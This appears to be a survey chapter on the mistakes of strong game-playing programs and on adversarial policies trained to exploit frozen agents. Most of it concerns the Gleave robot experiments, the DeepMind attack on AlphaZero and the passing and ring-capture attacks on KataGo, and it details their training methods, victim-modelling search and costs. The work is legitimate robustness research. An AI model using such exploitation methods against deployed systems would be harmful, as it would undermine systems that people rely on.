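Self-play results prove that the strongest programs are imperfect. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) notes that Black and White both win some self-play games, whereas perfect play would always produce the same result. Measuring how far the programs fall short of perfect play requires positions with known answers.

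An early comparison of programs with perfect play used awari, an African game in which players sow stones around a ring of pits and capture some of them. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the outcome of all 889 billion reachable positions and found that perfect play leads to a draw. They then checked eight games from a 2000 tournament between two leading programs, which people had expected to play almost perfectly. Marvin chose a correct move 82 per cent of the time and Softwari 87 per cent. A move counted as wrong if it led to fewer captures than possible, even if it did not change the winner, and the average loss was about a quarter of a stone per move. Marvin made 13 wrong moves in the final game and still won. Both programs relied on opening books and endgame databases, so the results are better evidence about whether programs deserve a reputation for expert play than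 about self-play.

The most recent comparison for self-play uses small games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained their own AlphaZero agents and checked them against exact solvers. In Connect Four, the agent matched the solver on 78.5 per cent of moves in 60 games against itself, and every game contained at least one error. On 56 randomly generated positions, the match rate fell to 59 per cent. The solver also scores faster wins higher, so some mismatches may not have changed the result.

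Kong and colleagues also tested Chomp, in which players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On a 10-by-11 grid, the agent chose a winning move only 47 per cent of the time when one was available. They then added the solver's answers to the training. The new agent played 60 games without an error, so the network could represent good play that self-play alone had not produced. It still made errors on 6 of 35 random positions.

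Chess allows much larger tests, because captures simplify the game and databases called tablebases list the perfect result for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran Leela Chess Zero on all the positions in a set of three- and four-piece endgames where a wrong move could change the result. They counted only moves that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. For the six four-piece endgames, about 20.6 million positions in total, their counts give these error rates:

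| Network | Without search | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.003% |

Training and search both greatly reduce mistakes. With a search of 400 visits, the strong network made 714 mistakes in the four-piece positions and none in the three-piece ones. The remaining mistakes occurred in positions where the win, or the punishment for a wrong move, was many moves away. Without search, the network also erred more often at distances for which the database contains few positions. The network may have had too little practice on these rare positions, but Haque and colleagues did not check how often they appeared in training.

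In a few cases, a small search replaced the network's correct move with a wrong one because the value head overrated the wrong move. One such error persisted up to 1,600 visits and disappeared by 2,700. In another position, where the network was wrong from the start, the search needed about 12,000 visits to correct the error.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the comparison to positions with five pieces and to Stockfish, which uses a different search method and a much smaller network. Without search, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero both had overall error rates between roughly 1 and 2 per cent, so such errors are not unique to the AlphaZero design. In one endgame where White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn, 87 per cent of Stockfish's mistakes came when White was attacking the pawn, a chance that human players seldom miss.

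Go has no equivalent of tablebases, because the board fills up during play. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, instead used 22 endgame problems by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In these problems, secure stones divide the board into small areas that do not affect one another. A solver can compute each area's value separately and combine the values to find the best move, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long. White moves first in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play.

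A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58 per cent of the original problems without search and in 74 per cent with 100 visits. A much weaker network did so in 40 per cent without search and 44 per cent with 100 visits. Husna and Müller also tested 126 positions from perfect games that the solver had played from modified versions of the problems. Most of these positions had several winning moves, and the strong network chose one in 94 per cent of the positions without search and 98 per cent with search.

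The strong network's results first improved and then got worse as Husna and Müller raised the number of visits from 100 to 102,400. In one problem, White can win only by playing K1, but KataGo switched between three losing moves and always put K1's chance of winning below 40 per cent. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with more visits. The value head rated winning and losing moves almost equally, so additional visits did little to help the search distinguish them.

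Small error rates add up over a game. KataGo played White against the solver from 120 winning positions and lost 11 times, because a single losing move is enough against a perfect opponent. (The paper gives the search as 500 visits per move, but Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, the thesis behind it, gives 100.)

Many of these mistakes would also be hard for people to avoid. Husna recounts that Berlekamp beat a Japanese champion from such an endgame, then swapped colours and won again. Such errors would not count against KataGo under the human standard that Tseng and colleagues proposed, but many of the blunders that Lan and colleagues found would.

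Solvers are beginning to give exact answers to a question in Go that matters more for attacks: whether a player can capture a particular group. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses 83 problems that a solver settled, out of 106 from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun. The solver proves which part of the board matters and ignores moves elsewhere. In two problems, it found a first move that works but differs from the book's answer. One of these moves was rejected in the book because it saves the group but leaves it with less territory, so even an exact answer depends on the goal set for the solver.

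### Reaching a bad position

The success rate on a set of positions depends heavily on who chose them. The same KataGo network, without search, was right 58 per cent of the time on the original endgame problems and over 99 per cent of the time on 371 simplified ones. Neither figure is a guide to how KataGo would do against an opponent who steers the game towards particular positions. A program that errs in one position in 30,000 could still lose every game if an opponent can reliably bring about one of those positions.

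Conversely, a program may misjudge a position that never arises because its own moves avoid it. Fixed positions are more informative when they come from games that an attacker has won. Researchers later used such recorded positions, with rings of stones, to test transformer networks. Lan and colleagues had no such games, and acknowledged that they could not steer a program into the positions they had found. They suggested training an opponent against one particular program and building the discovered blind spots into its training.

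## Trained opponents before the attack on KataGo

Other researchers had already trained opponents against particular frozen programs. The first of these opponents played against simulated robots that had learned simple sports by self-play. A DeepMind team later used a similar approach in Go, against a private copy of AlphaZero.

### Simulated robots

Most earlier attacks on agents trained by reinforcement learning tampered with the agent's input, for instance by slightly altering the pixels of a camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out that attackers can rarely do this in practice. A pedestrian can walk in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera image. Gleave and colleagues therefore let the attacker control only the other player in a two-player game.

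The attacker can play against the victim without limit and see its actions, but not its weights or internal activity. This is less access than the gray-box attacker has in the Go experiments. The victim's weights stay fixed during the attack, which Gleave and colleagues consider realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then stop changing it.

Write $s$ for the state of the game, $a_\alpha$ for the adversary's action, $a_\nu$ for the victim's, and $T$ for the rule that gives the probabilities of the next state. Once the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the adversary faces a one-player problem with its own transition rule:

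$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The adversary does not know $\pi_\nu$, so even if it knows the physics of the game, it cannot work out $T_\alpha$ and has to learn by trial and error.

The victims were agents that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. These agents had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each agent controls a body in a physics simulator, and its input includes the positions of its opponent's joints. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, the winner is the humanoid still standing after the other falls. Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the agents control four-legged bodies.

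Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train its victim. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave the adversary a reward only at the end of each game, which was positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 per cent of its games as the blocker, compared with 47 per cent for the normal blocker. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without touching it. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either.

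In Sumo Humans, a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games against the other two victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The sumo results also depend on a change in the rules. The victims had learned under a more lenient rule from Bansal and colleagues, who called it a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss.

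To check whether any strange opponent would confuse the victims, Gleave and colleagues tried one that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, but 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend, where a kicker can miss without any help from the goalkeeper.

A further test replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position, so that the runner was in effect blind to the blocker. The blockers' win rates changed as follows:

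| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blind runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Blindness helped the runner against the adversary, so the adversary must have won through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. The blind runner is also worse than the normal one against an ordinary blocker but far better against the adversary, so the results fit no single ranking. Gleave and colleagues concluded that non-transitivity can appear even in games that seem transitive when people play them, such as football and sumo, and they advised caution with training methods that assume transitivity.

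They also fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent produces in the victim's network. Under this model, the adversary produced the least probable activity. The random opponent produced activity that was only slightly more probable, yet it hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. The victim therefore fell because the adversary had found particular unfamiliar inputs that led to bad actions, not just because the input was unfamiliar.

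The attack was much less effective in Sumo Ants, where the adversary's joint positions make up 15 of the victim's input numbers instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker influences more of its input. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### Retraining the robots

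The researchers tried to defend the victim by training it further against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. When the researchers trained the runner against both opponents, it did about as well against the adversary and lost less of its skill against the normal blocker, which won 57 per cent of games, up from 48 before the retraining.

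Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up. The researchers considered this some progress, because the adversary now had to interfere physically instead of merely confusing its victim. They suggested extending the defence to a growing pool of varied opponents. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), a later study of attacks in two-player games, trained stronger adversaries and found that retraining victims against them also gave substantial protection against adversaries trained with other algorithms.

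The robot experiments left considerable doubt about whether a far more capable program that looks ahead would have a comparable weakness. Wang and colleagues describe the victims in those experiments as below human level and note that in such environments an adversary can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions. A two-legged body is hard to keep upright, and the victims acted directly on the output of their networks, with no search that might have revealed a mistake in time.

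### Searching with the opponent's policy

Timbers and colleagues came to the problem from poker, where researchers already estimated exploitability with a tool called local best response. It combines a shallow search with a hand-written estimate of how good a situation is. Its results depend heavily on the settings. Against a single fixed strategy, its winnings ranged from about 0.5 to 3.8 big blinds a hand, depending on which bet sizes it could use. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.)

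Their own method, ISMCTS-BR, replaces the hand-written estimate with a neural network and the shallow search with a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation works like one of KataGo's playouts, with two differences:

1. In a game with hidden information, the method draws a possible hidden state, such as the opponent's cards. It uses the exact probabilities implied by the opponent's policy and actions so far. If a king and a jack were equally likely at first, and the opponent always bets with a king but only a quarter of the time with a jack, then a bet raises the probability of a king to 80 per cent.
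2. On the opponent's turns, the search takes the move from the opponent's own policy instead of applying the PUCT formula.

The network then learns from the search and the final results, as in AlphaZero. Both players in Go can see the full state of the game, so the search differs from an ordinary one only in how it treats the opponent's turns.

That difference changes how a search rates traps. Suppose a move wins (+1) if the victim answers badly and loses (−1) if it answers well, and the victim's policy gives the good answer a probability of 0.1. An ordinary search that finds the good answer rates the move close to −1, because it models the opponent as playing that answer. A search that takes the answers from the victim's policy rates the move at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

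Timbers and colleagues first checked the method in games where the best possible result was known. Against opponents that play at random, it collected at least 95 per cent of the possible winnings in most games. Against a poker opponent that always calls, it collected 97 per cent in limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, and about 99 per cent in a no-limit version.

Opponents this simple ignore the state of the game. For a harder test, the researchers used CFR+, an algorithm that gradually approaches an equilibrium. They stopped it after ten iterations, while its strategies were still exploitable. Against these strategies, the method collected between 95 and 99.9 per cent of the possible winnings in small versions of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and Scotland Yard, a board game about a chase.

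In Leduc poker, they also compared two strategies with almost the same exploitability. Always folding has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from seven rounds of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01. The adversary had more difficulty learning to exploit the second, so the course of its training shows a difference in difficulty that the final score doesn't.

Against Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, the learned adversary won 1.26 big blinds a hand. Local best response, a simpler, hand-tuned attack, had won only 0.52 and 0.76 when it could bet freely, but it had won 4.02 when researchers limited it to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds. The comparison is inexact because Timbers and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of Slumbot and used different betting options, but the learned adversary apparently missed more than two-thirds of what the simpler attack could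 win.

### The attack on AlphaZero in Go

For Go, Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero agents as victims. One agent's value head learned from the final results of games, as in the original program. The other's learned from the agent's own estimates 25 steps later in the game, and this agent won about 77 per cent of games between the two. Both victims used 800 simulations per move. The adversary's search predicted the victim's moves using only the victim's policy head, because running a full search at each of the victim's turns would have taken far more computation. An inaccurate model of the victim can weaken the adversary, but its wins are still evidence that the victim can be exploited.

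Adversaries trained directly against the full-strength victims won about 20 per cent of games against the original type and 40 per cent against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the stronger agent was more exploitable and warned against choosing between programs by head-to-head results alone. The warning is sound, but these win rates are weak evidence for the conclusion. A best response that plays both colours equally often wins at least half its games against any victim, so both adversaries were far from the best possible, and better ones might win more often against the original type than against the stronger one.

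A curriculum worked much better. The adversary first trained against a victim that used one simulation per move, then moved on to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, keeping what it had learned. An untrained adversary loses nearly every game against a full-strength victim, so it learns little about which moves help. A victim with one simulation is easier to beat, and the victim's policy head accurately predicts the moves it will play.

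Timbers and colleagues report results of "around 90%" with the curriculum. Wang and colleagues read win rates from the Timbers graph of 90 per cent against the victim without search and 65 per cent against the victim with 800 visits. If the adversary played each colour equally often, the victim's exploitability was at least 0.40 without search and at least 0.15 with it.

The published DeepMind paper does not describe how the adversary won. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the attack on KataGo, one of the researchers who carried out that attack recalled a final board from an earlier version of the DeepMind paper. The board did not look like the result of capturing a large ring of stones, which is how the main attack on KataGo works. Another commenter thought the earlier version described an error about passing at the end of the game, which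 some extra training could probably fix. Full game records might show how the adversary won, but the paper does not include them.

### How strong the victim was

AlphaZero's record against other champion programs says little about this victim. In those matches AlphaZero had a minute per move, enough for about 960,000 visits by the calculation of Wang and colleagues, compared with 800 here. The victim had never played KataGo or a human, and because DeepMind kept it private, outsiders could not arrange a match. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated its strength through other players, on the scale where the best human stood at 3,845:

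| Reference point | Estimate for the victim with 800 visits |
|---|---|
| GnuGo, a program of modest amateur strength | 3,174, around the world's top 300 |
| Pachi, a stronger amateur-level program, with 100,000 playouts | 3,419, around the top 100 |
| Pachi with 10,000 playouts | 3,813, just below the best human |
| Lee Sedol, by way of several AlphaGo versions | Slightly stronger than Lee Sedol |

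The estimates disagree because they rely on weak comparisons between players. The victim was rated 1,868 Elo points above Pachi with 10,000 playouts, so Pachi should win about one game in 47,000, which is too few to measure directly in any practical match. The estimate based on Lee Sedol extrapolates from a match with two hours of thinking time per player to one second per move, which is especially doubtful for a human. Wang and colleagues describe the victim as at least a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman, although their lowest estimate is nearer the top 300.

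Even at that level, the victim was a far harder target than the robots, and it used search. But nobody had yet beaten a clearly superhuman program in this way. Timbers and colleagues report no games between their adversary and other players, so the adversary may have found a specific weakness in the victim or may simply have become good at Go. Wang and colleagues, who were working on KataGo at about the same time, would hesitate to call it an attack if the adversary had simply become good at Go. They wanted to see non-transitivity, such as an adversary that beats the victim but loses to players the victim beats.

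According to the KataGo researcher in the same online discussion, about half of the people who commented on the project beforehand thought it extremely unlikely that such a weakness would be found, while the other half thought that weaknesses obviously existed and that demonstrating one was pointless. The researcher had expected weaknesses to exist but did not know how hard they would be to find, since an adversary would have to beat KataGo's search as well as its network.

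## The attacks on KataGo: early passing and captured rings

The project to attack KataGo began when Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, constructed a position by hand that KataGo handled badly. In the published position, Black's stones stand in separate columns, and Black can always win by connecting two columns as soon as White plays between them, and otherwise connecting any two. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 per cent of the games. Such a position is unlikely to arise in a normal game, so the researchers wanted an opponent that could find weaknesses and also steer KataGo into them.

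In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues described an adversary that got KataGo to pass while behind (*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*). By the end of that month they had trained another, which captured large rings of stones and beat KataGo at superhuman settings. The 2023 version of the paper covers both attacks.

### How the adversary learns

The attacker has gray-box access to KataGo and can make only legal moves. Anyone who can run a copy of a program, whether open-source or commercial, has at least this much access.

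Wang and colleagues built the adversary on KataGo's own training code. Training repeats three steps:

1. The adversary plays games against the frozen victim. It runs a tree search of 600 visits on each of its own turns.
2. Its network learns from these games much as KataGo's does, but only from positions where the adversary was to move. Learning from the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate the victim.
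3. When the adversary wins more than half its games, a stronger version of the victim takes over.

The researchers call this procedure victim-play. They judged an attack by how much compute it took to train as well as by its win rate, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the 2022 KataGo network, and needs about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position. Its training starts from random weights. The attacker could not start from the victim's weights without white-box access, and the researchers expected a random start to favour finding weaknesses over ordinary improvement at Go.

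As in the attack on AlphaZero, an untrained network learns little from constant losses. KataGo's extra training targets help because a lost game still shows who ended up owning each point. The curriculum in step 3 also helps. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints, which are networks saved throughout its training, and the attackers used these as a series of opponents. The passing attack used six checkpoints, all without search. The ring attack had 28 stages, starting with eleven checkpoints without search and continuing with the 2022 network at 2, 4, 8 and eventually 131,072 visits. Once the victim began to search, the adversary had to win 75 per cent of its games before moving to the next stage.

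### A search that models the victim

Like Timbers and colleagues, Wang and colleagues changed the adversary's search so that it did not use the adversary's own network to predict the replies of the victim, KataGo. They made two versions. A-MCTS-S (for "sample") draws the victim's reply at random from the victim's policy head. A-MCTS-R (for "recursive") runs the victim's own tree search at that point and takes the move it returns.

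Suppose the adversary can choose between a quiet move and a trap. The numbers on the right are values for the adversary, from −1 to +1.

```
adversary to move
 |
 +-- quiet move ......................... -0.4
 |
 +-- trap (victim to move)
      |
      +-- victim ignores the threat ..... +0.9
      +-- victim defends ................ -0.9
```

The victim's policy head gives the careless reply a probability of 95 per cent and the defence 5 per cent. Suppose the victim finds the defence nine times in ten when it searches first.

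| Adversary's search | Victim's reply in the tree | Value of the trap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Whatever looks worst for the adversary | Close to −0.9 | Quiet move |
| A-MCTS-S | Drawn from the policy head | 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.9 = +0.81 | Trap |
| A-MCTS-R | Result of the victim's search | 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.72 | Quiet move |

If the victim plays without search, A-MCTS-S is right to choose the trap, which an ordinary search would reject. A-MCTS-S also chooses the trap against a victim that searches, but that victim finds the refutation, as A-MCTS-R would have predicted. If the victim's search also missed the defence, A-MCTS-S and A-MCTS-R would both choose the trap.

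On its own turns, the adversary still uses the PUCT formula, with one change to the averages. Write $\hat V(x)$ for its network's value of a position $x$. The value of a candidate move $c$ is then a weighted average over the positions explored beneath it:

$$\bar V(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,\hat V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

The weight $w(x)$ is 0 for unfinished positions where it is the victim's turn and 1 for all others. The visit counts use the same weights. This weighting matches the training data, since the adversary's network never trains on the victim's turns.

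A-MCTS-R takes a lot of compute because it runs a separate search for every victim turn in the tree. Against a victim with a million visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need roughly 600 million evaluations for one move. The researchers therefore trained with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R mainly to measure how much A-MCTS-S's inaccurate model of the victim weakened the attack.

The first version of the KataGo paper acknowledges that the attack on AlphaZero used the same key idea and claims no major conceptual advance in method. It added the recursive search, the curriculum over checkpoints and, most importantly, a much stronger and publicly available victim.

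### Getting KataGo to pass

The first successful adversary takes a small territory in one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but at some point it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

The scoring rule does the rest. In this scaled-down example, the adversary is Black (X), KataGo is White (O), and komi is 6.5.

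```
7   . . X O . . .
6   . . X O . O .
5   . . X O . . .
4   . . X O . X .
3   . . X O . . .
2   . . X O . O .
1   . . X O . . .
    A B C D E F G
```

The black stone at F4 is hopeless, but under Tromp-Taylor rules it still counts. The empty area on the right therefore borders both colours, and its 18 points go to neither player. Black has 8 stones and 14 points of territory, for 22. White has 9 stones and 6.5 komi, for 15.5, and loses. If White had captured the stone at F4 before passing, it would have won by 34.5 to 21.

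KataGo's modified rules would not remove F4 either, because White's groups are not pass-alive. If White passed every turn, Black could capture them by filling the right side.

The passing adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, about 0.13 per cent of the estimated compute used to train that network.

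In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. It won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move before the game ended, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent, and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, though it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network put its own chance of winning at 98.6 per cent, close to the true figure of 98.8, so a neural network could predict the outcome, but KataGo's training had not prepared it for such positions.

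Exploiting some of the weakness required no training. A hand-written program that plays random moves as close to the edge as possible won 45 per cent of its games as White against the 2022 network playing without search. An earlier checkpoint lost every game to this program and to one that plays random moves anywhere on the board. These programs' wins usually depended on White's komi, whereas the trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

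### Did the adversary exploit the rules?

Go players were unimpressed. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a discussion on the Online Go Server forum, one player objected that the researchers had only beaten "the server, or the ruleset". Under the scoring people use, KataGo would have won the published games easily. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, commenters suggested that KataGo was following human conventions and the attackers had changed the goal.

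Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo was playing under rules it had trained on. Its training varied the rules from game to game and included them in the network's input. The version of Tromp-Taylor used in the tests was at least as common in training as any other set of rules. KataGo also has an option to pass more readily against people, but the researchers had turned it off. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers added that KataGo would not have won the sample games under any area-scoring rules it had ever supported.

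When KataGo has enough visits to search past two passes, its search finds that passing would lose, and it plays on. This is further evidence against the idea that it was pursuing a different goal, and it led one critic on LessWrong to withdraw the claim about mismatched rules.

A narrower objection remains, which is that the lost positions look very much like ones in which KataGo's modified rules would remove the dead stones and passing would be harmless. Self-play may have produced few examples of the difference. Another commenter argued that the network's initial assessment doesn't have to be right about everything, because the search exists to correct it. The researchers, several of whom worked at the research organisation FAR AI, grant on its website *Adversarial policies in Go* that KataGo's prediction of victory is right in a way, since the scattered stones would be simple to capture.

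The first version of the paper overstated the attack's resistance to search, reporting that the adversary won 54 per cent of games against KataGo with 64 visits. According to the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's creator, David Wu, could reproduce the early passes without search, but found that even a tiny amount of search stopped them. The researchers later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches. With A-MCTS-S, the adversary won only 15 per cent of games against KataGo with 8 visits. With A-MCTS-R, it won 88 per cent against 8 visits, but 8 per cent against 16. The passing attack therefore exposes a real error in the network, but is little evidence of a weakness in KataGo as people normally use it.

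### The rule against early passing

To stop the attack, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code. After the search, the program sets the probability of passing to zero if it still has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. It also cannot play inside that territory, because it might otherwise fill in its own eyes while waiting for the game to end.

The passing adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the victim with this rule, which showed that it had no other way to beat KataGo. But the rule makes KataGo keep playing long after the result is clear, which annoys human opponents. The fix also relies on the kind of hand-written Go knowledge that AlphaZero's method was meant to avoid.

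The passing rule also created a new weakness. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. At the end of a game, the defended KataGo may have no other move and be forced to play there. In one example, the normal program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the defended one plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. The researchers discovered this when they trained an adversary starting from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. The adversary learned to set up seki repeatedly, but it lost to the normal program.

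### Capturing a ring

The researchers then trained a new adversary from random weights against the defended victim. Early on, it won by exploiting miscounted liberties in various shapes. After about 220 million training steps, it lured KataGo into building huge groups with few liberties, surrounded by single stones in atari and ko fights. This worked when KataGo played without search but hardly ever when it used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly built rings.

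A ring is a closed loop of KataGo's stones that surrounds some of the adversary's stones and is itself surrounded by others. This small example shows how a ring can be captured. KataGo is Black (X). The example assumes that White's outer stones are safe and that White also holds H4, just outside the diagram.

```
7   O O O O O O O
6   O X X X X X O
5   O X O O O X O
4   O X O . O X .
3   O X O . O X O
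2   O X X X X X O
1   O O O O O O O
    A B C D E F G
```

Black's ring of 16 stones has two liberties, D3 and G4. The white group inside it also has two, D3 and D4. If it is Black's turn, Black can save the ring by playing D3. This leaves the white group with only D4, where Black will capture it before White can capture the ring. If Black plays elsewhere, White plays G4 and the ring is lost. If Black then plays D3, White fills the ring's last liberty at D4. Black therefore has to recognize that the ring is in danger before White plays G4.

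Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, wrote a commentary on one full game, which FAR AI published. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and the passing rule. White was an older version of the adversary, trained for 498 million steps. White's opening was poor, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent. A strong human would also have had a large advantage against this opening.

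At move 20, White began to build a compact square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones were dead. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it ignores moves there.

At move 74, White began using the "dead" stones in an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which had meanwhile linked up into a loop. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. Several straightforward moves would have worked, and Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 it could no longer save the loop. The game lasted another 109 moves, but the loss of the loop had decided it, and White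 won by 83.5 points.

The ring attack did not depend on the scoring convention, because KataGo lost a large group that it could have saved. The mood on the Online Go Server forum changed in response. In a later part of *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a member who thought much of the earlier criticism had been deserved welcomed the ring attack as "like a redemption story".

### Win rates and cost

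Wang and colleagues tested the fully trained version, the original cyclic adversary, against the 2022 KataGo network without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits throughout. The intervals below are exact 95 per cent confidence intervals for the win rate, calculated from the number of games.

| KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Win rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
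| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1,000,000 | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

KataGo did about equally badly with the passing rule, losing 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. The attack therefore does not depend on the artificial rule under which the adversary trained.

The attack's win rate clearly drops between 4,096 and one million visits, since the intervals do not overlap. The further drop at ten million visits could be chance, because the last two intervals overlap heavily. Even at ten million visits, the lower end of the interval is above one half. At that setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and uses over a hundred times as many visits as ELF OpenGo did against professionals.

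The results also give a measure of inference-compute robustness, the rate at which extra search helps the victim. The adversary's win rate of 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, and its 72 per cent at ten million visits to a lead of about 160. That increase in visits is a little over eleven doublings, so KataGo gained about 40 points per doubling, or roughly 30 to 50 allowing for the small sample at ten million visits. Against ordinary opponents it gains nearly 150. This comparison somewhat understates how much search helps against the adversary, because the researchers ran the largest searches on many parallel threads, which makes each visit less effective, and because the figure of 150 comes from much smaller searches.

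Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the estimated cost of the victim. An earlier version did nearly as well for much less:

| GPU-days | Share of victim's training | Win rate against defended KataGo, 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The estimate of KataGo's training compute is meant as a lower bound, so the true shares may be smaller. Most of the adversary's compute went to running KataGo. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2 per cent of the number KataGo had played in its own training, but in the later stages KataGo searched thousands of positions before each move.

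The adversary's own search contributed little. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more did not help. It tended to win or lose by large margins, because it gives away most of the board to build its trap and has almost nothing left if the trap fails. In the games FAR AI published from the 4,096-visit matches, most wins were by more than 100 points, and the two losses were by 155.5 and 231.5. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, the adversary built no rings and won no games.

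Late in its training, the adversary beat KataGo's 2022 network and a fairly recent predecessor but did badly against a much weaker, early checkpoint. When far ahead, that checkpoint often made unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. Pelrine compares this to human beginners, who defend too often because they can't tell when a threat is real.

### Losing to a novice

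The adversary is a poor Go player. FAR AI's *Human games* contains two games in which Tony Wang, a novice and one of the lead researchers, beat the original cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. Wang beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points with each colour.

Two games by one person would be thin evidence, but the researchers also put the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. (Kyu ranks count down towards 1 as players improve.)

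The comparison's one flaw is that the adversary's search still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's policy head, so it had the wrong model of every human it played. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much, because the adversary also transferred poorly between versions of KataGo, but they did not test this. Even so, the losses to beginners mean that the adversary beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by becoming good at Go with less training. People later learned to carry out the attack themselves.

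### Why KataGo does not notice

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for nearly the whole game. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

Sometimes KataGo's estimate swung back and forth first. In another game on the website of FAR AI, KataGo had White and 4,096 visits, and a ko fight affected the fate of its ring:

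| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Under 1% |
| 254 | Over 99% |
| 266 | Under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points.

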